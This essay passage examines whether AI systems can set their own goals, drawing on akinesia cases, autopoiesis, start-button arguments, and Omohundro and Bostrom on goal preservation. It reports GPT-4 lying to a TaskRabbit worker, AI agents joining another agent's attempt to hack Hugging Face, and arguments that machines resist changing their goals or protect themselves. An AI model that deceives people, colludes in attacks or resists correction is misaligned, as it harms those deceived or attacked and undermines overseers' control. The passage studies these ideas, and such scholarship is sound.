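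The proposal assumes that the capability is available without the goals, which Roitblat and the others doubt. It shows what some leading researchers believe, but it will be evidence about what is possible only once somebody has built a powerful version. Leaving the goals out may also take some work. *Goals Without Authors*, from LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded, argues that models pick up a sense of what it is to pursue goals by imitating human writing, much of which expresses somebody's goals. If so, ordinary language model training does not produce a pure oracle.

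### People who follow orders and people who start nothing

Imaginary oracles are limited evidence, but some real people come close to having general intelligence without setting their own goals. The easy example is someone who spends their working life carrying out other people's orders. Nobody thinks an accountant lacks general intelligence just because clients choose the work. *The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022) even defines general intelligence as "work on command", a definition based on what businesses need.

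But the accountant does have goals of their own. They took the job for their own reasons, do other things in the evening, and might refuse an order to falsify the books. The example still shows that we judge someone's intelligence by their work and hardly think about who asked for it. To test whether intelligence can survive without self-set goals, we need a person who has lost the ability to get started on anything.

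Neurologists have described such people. Carbon monoxide poisoning or, in some cases, a wasp sting can cause the condition by damaging the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain. These deep structures are involved in starting and selecting actions. Left alone, a patient may do nothing for hours without feeling bored.

Laplane, Baulac and colleagues (1984), in *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia*, reported three patients of this kind who had little or no trouble with movement. Their inertia lifted when somebody stimulated them, and the paper described their intellectual capacities as normal. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues later described eight patients who had also lost their drive but kept their intellectual function. Brain scans of seven of them showed reduced activity in the prefrontal cortex, which people use for planning, although the visible damage was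 elsewhere. Laplane and Dubois (2001), in *Auto-Activation Deficit*, added that outside stimulation can reverse the deficit completely, and that patients typically say their mind is empty without it.

Laplane's patients, who started almost nothing, can be compared with a language model between prompts. The comparison helps Chen and colleagues, because the doctors who examined the patients did not think they had become less intelligent. The cases are also a problem for Kugele and Franklin (2020), who point out in *General Intelligence Requires Autonomous, Cognitive, Intentional Agents* that people with reduced autonomy suffer from problems such as loss of interest or poor attention. They infer that a complete absence of autonomy is "surely inconsistent with general intelligence". But the illness of Laplane's patients seems to have taken away their initiative and left their intelligence largely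 intact, which suggests that the two can vary separately.

Kugele and Franklin could correctly reply that the patients had reduced autonomy, not a complete absence of it. Some of them even performed elaborate compulsive routines that nobody had asked for. But nobody has met a person with no autonomy at all, so there is no human evidence for the claim about complete absence. Kugele and Franklin's requirement is also milder than it sounds. An agent must act "in pursuit of their own agendas", and they count a program trained on a reward signal as having such an agenda. A chess program trained by reward would therefore pass, even though its makers chose the reward.

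The patients' cases don't settle the matter in favor of Chen and colleagues either. The patients fell ill after growing up with ordinary curiosity and ambitions, so their cases show that a person can keep intelligence after losing initiative, but not whether a child who had never wanted anything could become intelligent. Intelligence tests also supply every question, so they act as the kind of prompt that these patients respond to. Roitblat objects that tests contain only questions somebody has already formulated. A normal score therefore can't show whether a patient would still be good at finding questions.

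### A word or an ability

Some of this disagreement would disappear if people stopped using the phrase "general intelligence" and described the machine instead. Roli and colleagues could agree with Chen and colleagues that a certain system answers hard questions in every field and never starts anything by itself. If they then disagreed only about whether to call it a general intelligence, they would be arguing about a word. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post replying to the Nature comment, makes this its main objection, disputing the question Chen and colleagues asked more than their answer. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) is more practical and lists ten faculties to look for. One of them is executive functions, described as "abilities that facilitate goal-directed behavior", which doesn't specify where the goal comes from.

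A testable disagreement remains about whether a machine can choose which problems to work on. Someone could ask the oracle which open question in biology most deserves ten years of work. Answering requires judging what is important, what is feasible and what other people have overlooked, which Roitblat thinks machines leave to us. If the oracle answers well, it can choose problems without having a goal of its own. If it answers badly while solving every problem people give it, Roitblat is right about a real gap. Grading the answer might take ten years. The results so far are partial. Anthropic's comparison of Claude with its researchers concerned only the next step in a project that already had an aim.

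The argument about babies and patients also rests on a second factual question, which is whether a system can become good at everything without having had goals of its own along the way. Weinbaum and Veitas suggest that it can't, while Bengio's proposal depends on something close to the opposite. Clearer definitions won't answer this question. Neither the imaginary oracle nor Laplane's patients help, since nobody had to train the oracle and the patients learned what they knew before they fell ill.

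Someone could object that a good colleague mentions problems you hadn't noticed, while the oracle only answers the questions it is given. But with no other change, the oracle would also raise unexpected problems if its owner added a timer and a standing instruction to report every morning what the owner should have asked. A critic can reply that the initiative isn't really the machine's, because a person wrote the instruction. The critic is then objecting to where the goal came from, not to anything the machine can't do.

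The ability that matters to the four-step argument that general AI is impossible if machines can't set goals is therefore choosing good problems on request. A proof that no machine could learn to do this would rule out general AI, no matter who supplied the machine's first goal.

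## The argument that only living things have goals of their own

Johannes Jaeger, a biologist and philosopher at the University of Vienna, thinks that even bacteria have goals of their own and that no AI system does. A bacterium looking for food swims in short, straight runs, and between runs it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It tumbles less often when the sugar around it is getting more concentrated, so overall it drifts towards the sugar. It has no brain, and it doesn't always find food. But the sugar helps keep it alive, and Jaeger points out that nobody gave it the goal of staying alive.

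The argument depends on autopoiesis, a living thing's continuous production of its own parts. A cell's metabolism makes proteins, fats and nucleic acids. The proteins work only after folding into the right shape, and they fold correctly only in the regulated fluid inside the cell. To regulate the fluid, the cell needs a membrane with transport proteins in it, and metabolism makes both the membrane and the proteins. Each process needs the others, and if they stop for long the cell dies. The cell takes in food from outside, but it makes the machinery that processes the food.

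Jaeger's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Organisms produce and maintain themselves.
2. This gives every organism a goal that nobody assigned to it, which is to go on existing.
3. An organism's other goals grow out of that one.
4. Algorithms do not produce or maintain themselves.
5. Therefore algorithms have no goals of their own.

Jaeger uses the term "natural agency" for an organism's ability to define and pursue its own goals, which he says requires neither thought nor intention. He accepts that an algorithm can have a purpose, and even some freedom to choose among tasks, but he thinks it always acts on somebody's behalf.

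Self-production might be one source of goals among several, just as flapping is one way to fly. The conclusion that only living things have goals of their own follows only if nothing else can produce a goal. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) makes this further claim. It holds that motivation ultimately comes from being fragile and mortal, so a system that can't die, or at least suffer damage, has no reason to do anything.

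### Where the argument comes from

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed the idea of autopoiesis in the 1970s to explain what distinguishes living things from nonliving things. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turned it into a test for agents. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, must be a source of activity rather than only being moved by outside forces, and must regulate that activity by some norm of its own. They thought robots usually fail the first condition. A robot counts as one thing because its makers assembled it and an observer finds it useful to treat it as a unit, whereas a cell builds its own boundary.

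Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio's 2015 book *Biological Autonomy* distinguishes two layers that Jaeger also uses. An organism has to keep producing itself, and it has to act on its environment in ways that help it do so. The bacterium's metabolism belongs to the first layer and its swimming to the second.

Their approach has competitors. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, compares it with a "dynamical" strategy for explaining the agency of organisms. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil based their model of artificial agency on a definition by the philosopher Denis Walsh, which depends on whether a system can treat its circumstances as opportunities for, or obstacles to, reaching its goals. That definition doesn't mention self-production. But Walsh co-wrote, with Jaeger, the 2024 paper that reserves agency for organisms.

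Several recent works restate the older position. Barandiaran's *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025) traces agency from self-maintaining protocells, simple precursors of living cells, up to human autonomy. *Transforming Agency* (2024) applies the test from *Defining Agency* to language models and finds that they fail it, although software that turns them into agents makes them somewhat more like the source of their own actions. *A Matter of Time* (2026) treats self-maintenance as enough for having a goal but not for full agency. Citing Jaeger and colleagues, it says full agency also requires adjusting behaviour in light of what hasn't happened yet.

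These writers disagree about whether machines could ever have goals of their own. Barandiaran and colleagues said that the organisation they had in mind "is not restricted to living organisms". *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) starts from the same facts as Jaeger, including that organisms are autopoietic and set their own goals, but treats them as design lessons for engineers.

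### Embodiment and the large world

Jaeger lists two more differences between organisms and algorithms. The first is embodiment. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one program can run on many machines. A cell has no such separation. Its DNA encodes the enzymes that read DNA, and those enzymes work only because they fold in ways the DNA doesn't specify. A chess program, by contrast, doesn't help make the chip it runs on. Jaeger says putting the program in a robot doesn't change this, because somebody still has to supply the sensors, the motors and the rules that connect them to the program.

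The other difference is based on the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, every problem is well structured, as in Roitblat's example of chess. In a large world, information is scarce and often misleading, and most problems aren't defined in advance. For example, someone who moves to a new town and wants to be happy there has to work out what the problem is before trying to solve it.

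Jaeger thinks no algorithm can take this step, because it leads to a regress. To search for what is relevant, a program needs to know where to look, but deciding where to look requires another search for what is relevant. Organisms avoid the regress because some things are good or bad for them. To an algorithm, he says, everything and nothing is relevant at the same time. He adds that a small world can be astronomically large, so more training data wouldn't help.

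However, the bacterium doesn't work out what is relevant either. Jaeger and colleagues attribute its inherited ability to tell food from poison to trial and error over countless generations, and say that a bacterium can develop new models of its world only through natural selection, not by learning. A trained network also starts work with sensitivities it got from a long process of trial and error. Jaeger would reply that food matters to the bacterium and nothing matters to the network. That may be right, but then the regress adds nothing to the case against machines, which again rests on the claim that only self-producing things have anything at stake.

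### Uses that nobody can list

In a 2022 paper, Roli and colleagues, including Jaeger, make an argument that depends less on what it is to be alive. They claim that nobody could list all the uses of an object in advance. A screwdriver can tighten screws, open paint tins, wedge doors and scrape putty off windows. An engine block can drive a car, serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold wine bottles in its cylinders, weigh down paper or crack coconuts. They also claim that no use follows logically from another. For example, you can't deduce that an engine block's corners will break a coconut from the fact that it is heavy enough to hold down paper.

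They then argue that an algorithm works only by deduction from the categories its makers gave it, explicitly or through the training data. A planning program could discover that an engine block can crack a coconut if its database said that engine blocks have hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. But then its makers would have supplied the facts from which the answer follows. In their view, choosing goals depends on noticing opportunities for action, so a system that can't notice new uses for things can't form new goals. They conclude that some things organisms do can't be computed.

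Even if nobody can list the possibilities in advance, it doesn't follow that no program can find them. Nobody can write out all the whole numbers, yet a short program will reach any of them eventually. A program needs a procedure for generating and testing possibilities, not a list of results. Roli and colleagues consider a robot that bumps into things at random until a coconut breaks. They object that the robot couldn't know which of its movements were progress, so success would be "blind luck over some unknown time scale". But natural selection also works without that knowledge, and Jaeger and colleagues credit it with the bacterium's abilities.

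A language model is also hard to fit into this argument, since it will list many unusual uses of an engine block when asked. Roli and colleagues could answer that people wrote the texts it learned from and that its makers chose what to train it for. That is true, though people also learn most of their tricks from other people. Roli and colleagues also say that a program's actions do not come from the history of its own internal organisation. A commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* replied that this sounds like a description of memory, which language models have in their trained weights.

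One of their examples is mathematical discovery, which they describe as a walk through dark rooms, an image borrowed from Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's last theorem. They say that the insight at each step "is not algorithmic". But AI systems running on ordinary computers have since proved long-standing conjectures, so either those proofs needed no insight of this kind or an algorithm can have it. This counts heavily against the claim that algorithms can't get beyond what their makers put into them, but it doesn't show that machines can set goals, since the systems worked on problems that people already cared about.

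### Whether goals require a life to lose

The idea that every goal grows out of staying alive has obvious exceptions. Parents die for their children, soldiers die for their countries, and Pacific salmon die after spawning. Jaeger says in a footnote that most self-sacrifice benefits offspring, relatives or other members of the species, so natural selection can explain it. He treats suicide as a separate and tragic exception, and observes that people have to work hard to overcome the instinct to survive.

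The explanation for self-sacrifice weakens Jaeger's argument more than he acknowledges in the footnote. If the salmon's behaviour makes sense only because it benefits its offspring, then its main goal isn't to go on existing, and its goal comes from the history of its ancestors rather than from its own effort to maintain itself, which is about to end. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a more realistic picture, in which evolution equipped organisms with an immense variety of drives that stand in for reproductive success, and no single goal governs them all. Hunger, fear and affection motivate different behaviour and sometimes conflict.

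Jaeger could make the weaker claim that goals grow out of being alive but don't always serve survival, which would also account for hunger strikers. But that wouldn't explain how wanting to live leads to wanting, say, to finish a symphony. Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge this gap in step 3 of the argument. In another footnote, they call staying alive the lower bound of an organism's norms and say that nobody yet fully understands how it connects to other kinds of norms.

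Bruiger (2021), in *The Value Alignment Problem*, argues that survival is the only final goal a true agent can have and that everything else it does serves its own existence, so the idea of an agent with an arbitrary final goal makes no sense. Bruiger also denies that a machine without autopoiesis would protect itself in order to finish a task, unless somebody instructed it to. That contradicts the usual argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on, which *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) traces to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro. Bruiger's denial is a prediction, so if a machine protected itself without such an instruction, he would have to say either that it was alive in the relevant sense or that he was wrong.

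The bacterium is also a poor example of setting a goal. It has the goal of staying alive, but it didn't choose that goal and can't revise it. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil describe single-celled organisms as self-regulating but not authentic, because their reactions depend on what kind of organism they are, not on what they have learned as individuals. Of the four senses of a self-set goal, the bacterium clearly meets the one about survival and perhaps the one about nobody having assigned the goal. Jaeger takes his definition of general intelligence from Roitblat, who includes "autonomously defining and adjusting goals", by which he meant the ability to find and frame a new problem. Showing that bacteria want to live and computers don't is weak evidence about which of them can do that.

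### A robot that looks after itself

Suppose that a robot keeps itself going by recharging its battery when it runs low and replacing its wheels when they wear out. Jaeger would say that it still has no goals of its own, because somebody else made both its body and the replacement parts. To have such goals, it would have to make its own parts, including the parts that make other parts. He adds that no method now used in AI works this way.

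Engineers use the word "autopoiesis" more loosely. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025) describes a software agent that "can be configured to exhibit autopoiesis" by maintaining its own boundary and rebuilding itself. Jaeger accepts that a program can emulate self-production, and notes that John von Neumann did something like it decades ago with cellular automata, grids of cells that change by simple rules. But Jaeger considers this a simulation of autopoiesis, because the program rebuilds a pattern in memory while a power station and a chip factory do the physical work.

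People can depend on manufactured parts too. Someone with a pacemaker relies on a part their body could never make, and nobody thinks this weakens their claim to their own goals. Jaeger could fairly answer that the rest of their body still makes itself. But that suggests a scale, with a pacemaker patient near one end, a robot that changes its wheels near the other, and a robot that ran its own chip factory somewhere in between. It isn't clear why goals should appear only at a particular point on the scale. Barandiaran and colleagues require that an agent's activity *contribute* to sustaining it, which a sufficiently self-reliant robot might manage, if it also determined the boundary between itself and its surroundings.

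Jaeger excludes programs for a different reason. An algorithm spends no energy to persist, and somebody can store it, erase it and reload it without affecting its performance, so it has nothing to lose. This is true of most software, but being storable can't be the whole difference, because bacteria that survive years of freezing still swim towards sugar once thawed. Unlike the program, though, the frozen bacteria can die for good. Engineers could make a robot similarly vulnerable by building it so that nobody could copy its memory, but it would be odd to say that this had given it desires. So vulnerability alone doesn't seem to be enough for having goals, even if Jaeger is right that it is necessary.

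### Imitation and the real thing

Jaeger would like to rename AI "algorithmic mimicry". In his view, a system could do everything a goal-setter does and still set no goals. This raises the question of how anyone could tell by observation whether a system sets its own goals.

Roli and colleagues considered the objection that organisms may only appear to have goals, and called it "quite serious". Their example of a merely apparent goal is a spot of red light in a San Francisco museum that darts away whenever a visitor tries to touch it. It looks as if it wants to escape, but a simple feedback device moves it. They deny making the same mistake about organisms, because their theory also explains how organisms maintain and repair themselves. This is a good reason to think that organisms differ from spots of light. It gives an observable difference between things that heal and things that don't,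 but not between real goal-setting and a perfect imitation.

Whether imitation is enough depends on what is being imitated. A simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet, but a simulated game of chess is still a game of chess. If having a goal is a bodily process like digestion, Jaeger is right that a simulation doesn't have goals. Picking a good research question looks more like chess. If a program reliably picked questions that turned out to be worth asking, a laboratory would have no reason to care whether it was only imitating the choice.

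Jaeger also makes a claim about performance, which is easier to check. He says that algorithms "cannot compete with us" in situations that call for setting intrinsic goals, using common sense or handling ambiguity. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the imitation might be perfect, since a perfect imitator could compete with us. The claim also looks weaker than it did in 2023, because Carlini's agents have since spent two weeks choosing their own next steps, although Carlini set their overall goal.

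Some writers doubt that there is a fact about whether a system has goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measurement shows only how well some formal model of goals fits the system. *Math for AI safety* (2026) recommends what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means treating a system as having goals when that helps to predict it. Its example is an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents took up another AI agent's goal of hacking the website Hugging Face. Treating the agents as having that goal would have helped anyone defending the site. Lawyers can take the same approach. *How to Count AIs* (2026), on legal liability for AI agents, uses "want" in a "purely behaviorist sense", which doesn't imply that an agent feels anything when it fails.

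Jaeger and colleagues reject this approach for organisms, which they say really are agents and don't merely behave as if they were. They may be right, but if the difference never shows up in behaviour, it can't support predictions about what AI systems will be unable to do.

### "Extremely unlikely" and "never"

Jaeger states his conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. In his abstract, he writes that it is "extremely unlikely" that anyone will develop true general AI within the current approach. Elsewhere he writes that a language model "never will" set its own goals, and that no purely algorithmic system is capable of true embodied agency, even inside a robot.

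Jaeger's "never" about language models follows from how he describes them. He says they are "by definition" programmed to do a specific task, so a model that did something else on its own initiative would no longer fit the description. This makes the claim true by definition, so it gives no information about what engineers might build. His "extremely unlikely" is a forecast, and he gives reasons for it. Before an algorithm could produce its own hardware, somebody would have to invent an architecture that supports real agency, a way of computing that doesn't separate software from hardware, and much more adaptable materials. He doubts that any of this will happen soon. These are sensible reasons to expect delay, but they don't show that such an algorithm is impossible.

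The claim about all algorithms needs more support than either of these. Roli and colleagues limit their conclusion to the "current algorithmic frame", which covers any program on any ordinary computer, although "current" makes the limit sound temporary. To defend the claim, Jaeger and colleagues appeal to the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no computable model can capture a living system completely. They concede that other researchers have simulated Rosen's own diagram of a self-producing system on a computer. They answer that the limit lies in formalising life, which would mean writing down all its possibilities beforehand, rather than in computing it. A blog review, also titled *Naturalizing relevance realization*, objects that Jaeger and colleagues consider only classical computation and leave out unconventional designs.

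Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, give a reason to be cautious about any such limit. Mathematicians have proved that some questions about physical models are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them in every case. But all these proofs rely on something infinite in the model, such as unlimited precision, and nobody has shown that nature contains anything infinite of this kind. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands still think researchers should take non-algorithmic possibilities seriously, and they don't conclude that minds are computers. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith have tried to prove a related limit in a different way.

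Even if Rosen was right, an incomplete model of an organism might leave out something that has nothing to do with goals. Roli and colleagues compare his result to Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic contains true statements its axioms can't prove, and add that such statements hardly ever matter in practice. If that comparison holds, a program might reproduce nearly everything an organism does, and someone would still have to show that choosing goals was among the exceptions.

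Jaeger doesn't rule out artificial things with goals. He predicts that if anyone creates a general AI, it will come out of a biological laboratory. Roli and colleagues mention robots built from living cells. Bruiger quotes two researchers in this field, Mo Ebrahimkhani and Michael Levin, who see "no principled reason" why future versions couldn't have the same agency as evolved organisms. If they are right, people could design and build something for their own purposes, and it could still have goals that nobody gave it.

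## The argument that a machine's goals always come from its makers

Many people would accept that a robot built from living cells could want something its makers never intended, but would still insist that a computer could not. They argue that a computer does whatever its program, training data and prompt lead it to do, and that people supplied all of these, so people must also have supplied any goal it pursues. This argument doesn't depend on whether the machine is alive.

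The premises are close to true. Some data comes from instruments, and AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, learned from games it played against itself, but people installed the instruments and set up the games. The argument goes wrong in its last step, because supplying the causes of something isn't the same as supplying the thing. If a teacher lends a pupil a shelf of spy novels and the pupil decides to join the intelligence service, the teacher helped cause that ambition but didn't supply it.

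The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram makes a different version of the argument in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A* (2017). He notes that we can describe a falling rock as obeying a law of motion or as achieving the "goal" of a lower-energy state. We can describe machines and brains in both ways too, and we tend to talk about goals when they are simpler to state than the rules. But he thinks nobody can meaningfully automate one thing people do, which is to "decide what we ultimately want to do".

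The claim that a machine cannot decide what we want is hard to deny, mostly because of the word "we". If a machine picked a career for someone, it would not have decided what that person wants unless the person came to want that career. The same is true of a careers adviser. Whether a machine could decide what the machine itself wants is a separate question, and Wolfram's account of goals treats machines and brains alike.

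### A factory with a start button

Vincenzo Calderonio, a researcher in law and computing, illustrates the argument in *The Start Button Problem* with an imaginary car factory that runs without people, except that somebody has to press a button before each production cycle. One day a part is missing. An ordinary program would stop, but these robots build a substitute out of other parts. The finished car works but doesn't match the blueprint. Although nobody asked for this change, Calderonio denies that the robots decided anything, because their makers had given them the ability to adapt, and whoever pressed the button had given them the aim of producing a car.

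Testers from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, gave OpenAI's model GPT-4 a task that involved getting past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. Following a hint from the testers, the model asked a worker on the errand service TaskRabbit to solve it. The worker asked whether it was a robot. When the testers prompted the model to reason, it wrote that it should make up an excuse, and it told the worker that it had a vision impairment. Nobody had instructed it to lie. Calderonio treats the lie, like the makeshift car part, as a way of carrying out the input.

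Calderonio considers the objection that people respond to outside triggers too. An alarm clock may wake someone every morning, but he doesn't count it as their start button, because they can stay in bed and because a living thing would do something even if no alarm rang. He says a program can neither refuse its trigger nor act without one. He argues that if a programmer added a line of code that made the machine disobey at random, the disobedience would express the programmer's will. He also rejects the comparison with children, whom parents eventually stop controlling, because an AI system needs somebody to activate it however capable it becomes.

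Much of this concerns when a machine runs, not what it aims at. A person can start a program once and leave it running for years on whatever its sensors pick up. And something that needs prompting can still have preferences that the prompter didn't supply. If a doctor's question roused one of Laplane's patients, who did almost nothing unprompted, and the patient asked for coffee rather than tea, that preference would not have come from the doctor.

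The point about staying in bed is more relevant because it concerns whether a machine can reject an aim. Language models sometimes refuse requests. Calderonio attributes such refusals to criteria that programmers built in, which is fair for a system that checks requests against a written list. But his treatment of the random case suggests that he would say the same of any refusal. If so, no machine could pass the test. One could equally attribute a person's refusals to whoever taught them right from wrong.

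### The same argument about people

People's goals have outside causes too. Nobody chooses their genes, their parents or the language they grow up speaking, and if these had been different, they would want different things. If having outside causes means a goal isn't your own, no human being has ever had a goal of their own. A defender of the argument could accept this, but then the claim would no longer distinguish machines from people.

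The defender therefore needs a criterion that excludes the machine and keeps the person. One candidate is intention, since engineers meant the machine to have its goal and evolution didn't mean us to have ours. But parents can also intend their children to have particular goals. Suppose a girl's parents plan from her birth that she will be a tennis champion, and at thirty she loves tennis. We might wonder whether the ambition is really hers, but to find out we would look at whether she plays when nobody is watching and what she did when she had the chance to stop, not at her parents' plans. The criterion also wouldn't exclude all machines, because a goal that got into a machine by accident would count as the machine's own.

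The individual's own past is a better candidate, and van Lier and Muñoz-Gil use it to decide whether a system's autonomy is authentic. A Mars rover fails their test because people prescribe both whether it explores and how. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, fails because it doesn't determine whether to do so or by what method. A laboratory robot that forms hypotheses, runs experiments on them and forms new hypotheses from the results can operate on its own for long periods, but it also fails because people still prescribe what it ends up doing.

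People pass this test, and a machine could too. Two copies of a language model start out identical, but if each keeps a record of its own successes and mistakes and acts on it, their behaviour will diverge because of their separate histories. Whether today's records are rich enough to count is a matter of degree. Someone who wants to exclude every machine can instead require that the agent be alive, and Calderonio ends by suggesting something like this, but that repeats the argument from autopoiesis. In each case, whether a machine is excluded depends on the criterion, and the fact that people built it is irrelevant.

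The comparison with people removes one reason for saying that machines can't have goals of their own, but none of this shows that any machine has them. The comparison would remove that reason just as well if it showed instead that people's goals are less their own than they think.

### Why a machine might refuse to change its goal

Another argument applies even to a machine that can rewrite any part of itself, including whatever determines which goal it pursues. Some people who have thought hard about advanced AI expect that such a machine still wouldn't change its final goal, because it would have no reason to.

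Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, predicted that self-improving systems would come to represent their goals as a utility function, which scores every possible outcome. He expected almost all of them to protect that function from modification, though he discussed some exceptions that would want to modify it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this tendency goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. Bostrom restricts the argument to final goals, since any sensible agent drops a subgoal when it learns of a better way to reach its final goals.

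The important detail is which goal does the judging. Call the agent's present goal $G$ and the proposed replacement $G'$, and let $U_G$ be the score that the present goal gives an outcome. The agent adopts the new goal only if

$$E[U_G \mid \text{adopt } G'] > E[U_G \mid \text{keep } G]$$

where $E$ stands for the average the agent expects. The new goal's own scores appear nowhere in the comparison.

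The standard example in this literature is a machine whose only final goal is to make paper clips. Suppose it can make 1,000 items a month, and somebody offers to change its goal to making staples. A staple manufacturer then offers it enough free wire for 3,000 items if it comes to care equally about clips and staples and lets the manufacturer inspect its code to confirm this.

| Choice | Clips | Staples | Score by the present goal | Score by the goal it would then have |
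|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go on wanting only clips | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Want only staples | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Want both, with the free wire | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 3,000 |

The machine decides by its current goal, which is to make clips, so it compares 0 clips with 1,000 and refuses, even though it would do as well by its own standard if its only goal were staples. By the same reasoning, it accepts the manufacturer's offer, because 1,500 clips are better than 1,000.

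Bostrom himself allows for exceptions of this kind. Other people may care what an agent's goals are and reward it for changing them. An agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they will trust it in a deal. Its original goal might concern its own character, such as becoming motivated by compassion. Or some part of its goal might take so many resources to store, and matter so rarely, that the agent does better by deleting it.

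In these cases a machine that reasons exactly as the argument describes ends up with a new final goal. The machine chose that goal, though its choice depended on the old one. The argument therefore supports the claim that such a machine will usually refuse to change its final goal, but not the claim that it can't. Someone who would never sell their house is still able to sell it. The argument also doesn't distinguish machines from people, since it applies to anything that has a single, clear final goal and reasons well about how to achieve it. Bostrom notes that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those goals are.

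### Cleverness and paper clips

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine could go on making paper clips forever. Many people find this incredible because they think the machine would notice that its goal was stupid. But noticing that most people would find a goal silly is a belief, and if Hume was right, beliefs don't move anyone to act without a desire. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and he borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show that this skill can go with strange goals. Parfit's example is a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pains on a future Tuesday. There may be something irrational about him, but he could still plan his weeks flawlessly.

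In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong says that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long, and one that needs twenty years to check what its goal is can't function. He defends a narrower version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal, provided that the goal isn't too complicated and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. He argues that anyone who denies this must believe there is some goal for which a society with a million years to try, and every motive to succeed, would fail to build an agent that pursued it efficiently.

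The thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goal can exist. Armstrong says he isn't trying to show that the two can vary freely over time, so it doesn't follow that a machine keeps the goal it started with. He also notes that the thesis is trivial for a machine built around a utility function, since a programmer can swap one function for another. Neural networks, evolved programs and human beings aren't built that way. The fixed-goal argument has the same limitation, because it describes an agent with a clear final goal stored separately from its beliefs, and nobody has found such a goal inside a language model.

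### Totschnig's reply

In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), Wolfhart Totschnig argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world could well change its final goal, because its goals depend on its beliefs.

Part of Totschnig's argument is that a machine that learns will also learn what its goal amounts to. Suppose the clip-making machine has turned most of the planet into clips and has to decide whether to use up the remaining paper and the remaining people who might want to clip it. It would have to decide whether an object that nobody can ever use to hold paper together is still a paper clip. If it decided yes, it could carry on, and if not, it could stop. Totschnig thinks more precise wording wouldn't remove the problem, because technical terms rest on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. For example, chemists once thought that a substance called phlogiston escaped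 from burning things. Someone who received an old instruction today to collect as much phlogiston as possible would have to decide what to do about it.

Defenders of the fixed-goal argument can say that the goal stays the same and only the machine's understanding of it improves, which seems right in many cases. A parent who stops shouting after learning that it does harm still has the same goal of being a good parent. In the phlogiston case, however, the old goal doesn't determine how to go on, so any decision adds something to it, much as Carlini's agent had to add something to the instruction to improve the code's overall quality. This seems to be a gap in the argument. The vaguer a machine's goal is, the more autonomy the gap leaves it, and a goal like serving humanity is almost entirely vague.

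Totschnig relies more on another argument. He says a general intelligence would understand that goals have force only because of the values or principles they serve. It would therefore refuse to keep pursuing goals just because it had been given them, and would adopt goals that seemed valid to it in light of its values. He thinks this holds whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will.

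But an agent can understand that a goal lacks a justification and still care about it. A football supporter can know that they would support another club if they had grown up twenty miles away, and still care about Saturday's result. Also, in Bostrom's picture the utility function is the agent's final goal, its deepest value, so there is no further value that could justify it. Totschnig can answer that reason does supply something further, which is a strong reply if Kant was right about that. Bostrom anticipated this reply and said that even if Kant was right, an agent might be superb at achieving its goals while lacking whatever faculty responds to such reasons.

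The philosopher Pär Segerdahl, writing on The Ethics Blog, accepts Totschnig's point that a goal such as driving a passenger safely home means nothing outside road traffic. But he objects that Totschnig has replaced one projection with another. People who worry about future AI picture it as a scaled-up version of today's machines, while Totschnig pictures it as a thoughtful human being reconsidering what matters in life. Nobody knows whether a machine with general intelligence would have that habit.

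### Why learning chess doesn't make a machine want anything else

*Artificial superintelligence and its limits* defends the narrower claim that an agent can learn new beliefs by itself, but can get a new desire only from desires it already has or from some outside influence. It uses a common philosophical picture in which beliefs are a map and desires are destinations. Better beliefs improve the map, but a better map doesn't determine where to go. Someone who wrongly believes it's raining can correct that belief by looking out of the window, but nothing they see there can correct a wish for rain.

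The paper then ranks desires by how "productive" they are, meaning how many kinds of situation they can guide action in. A rabbit's hunger is productive because it combines with different beliefs to yield different desires, such as a desire to eat salad when the rabbit believes there is some nearby. AlphaZero's desire is to arrange pieces on a digital board into a winning position. The program can derive from this a desire to move a particular pawn, but no desire about anything beyond the board. It doesn't even want to win chess matches in the ordinary sense, or it would try to persuade people to play against it. Since narrow desires yield only narrower ones, AlphaZero could improve forever without coming to want anything but winning positions. A machine that wanted to maximise paper clips, by contrast, might take up chess if beating AlphaZero would get it more clips.

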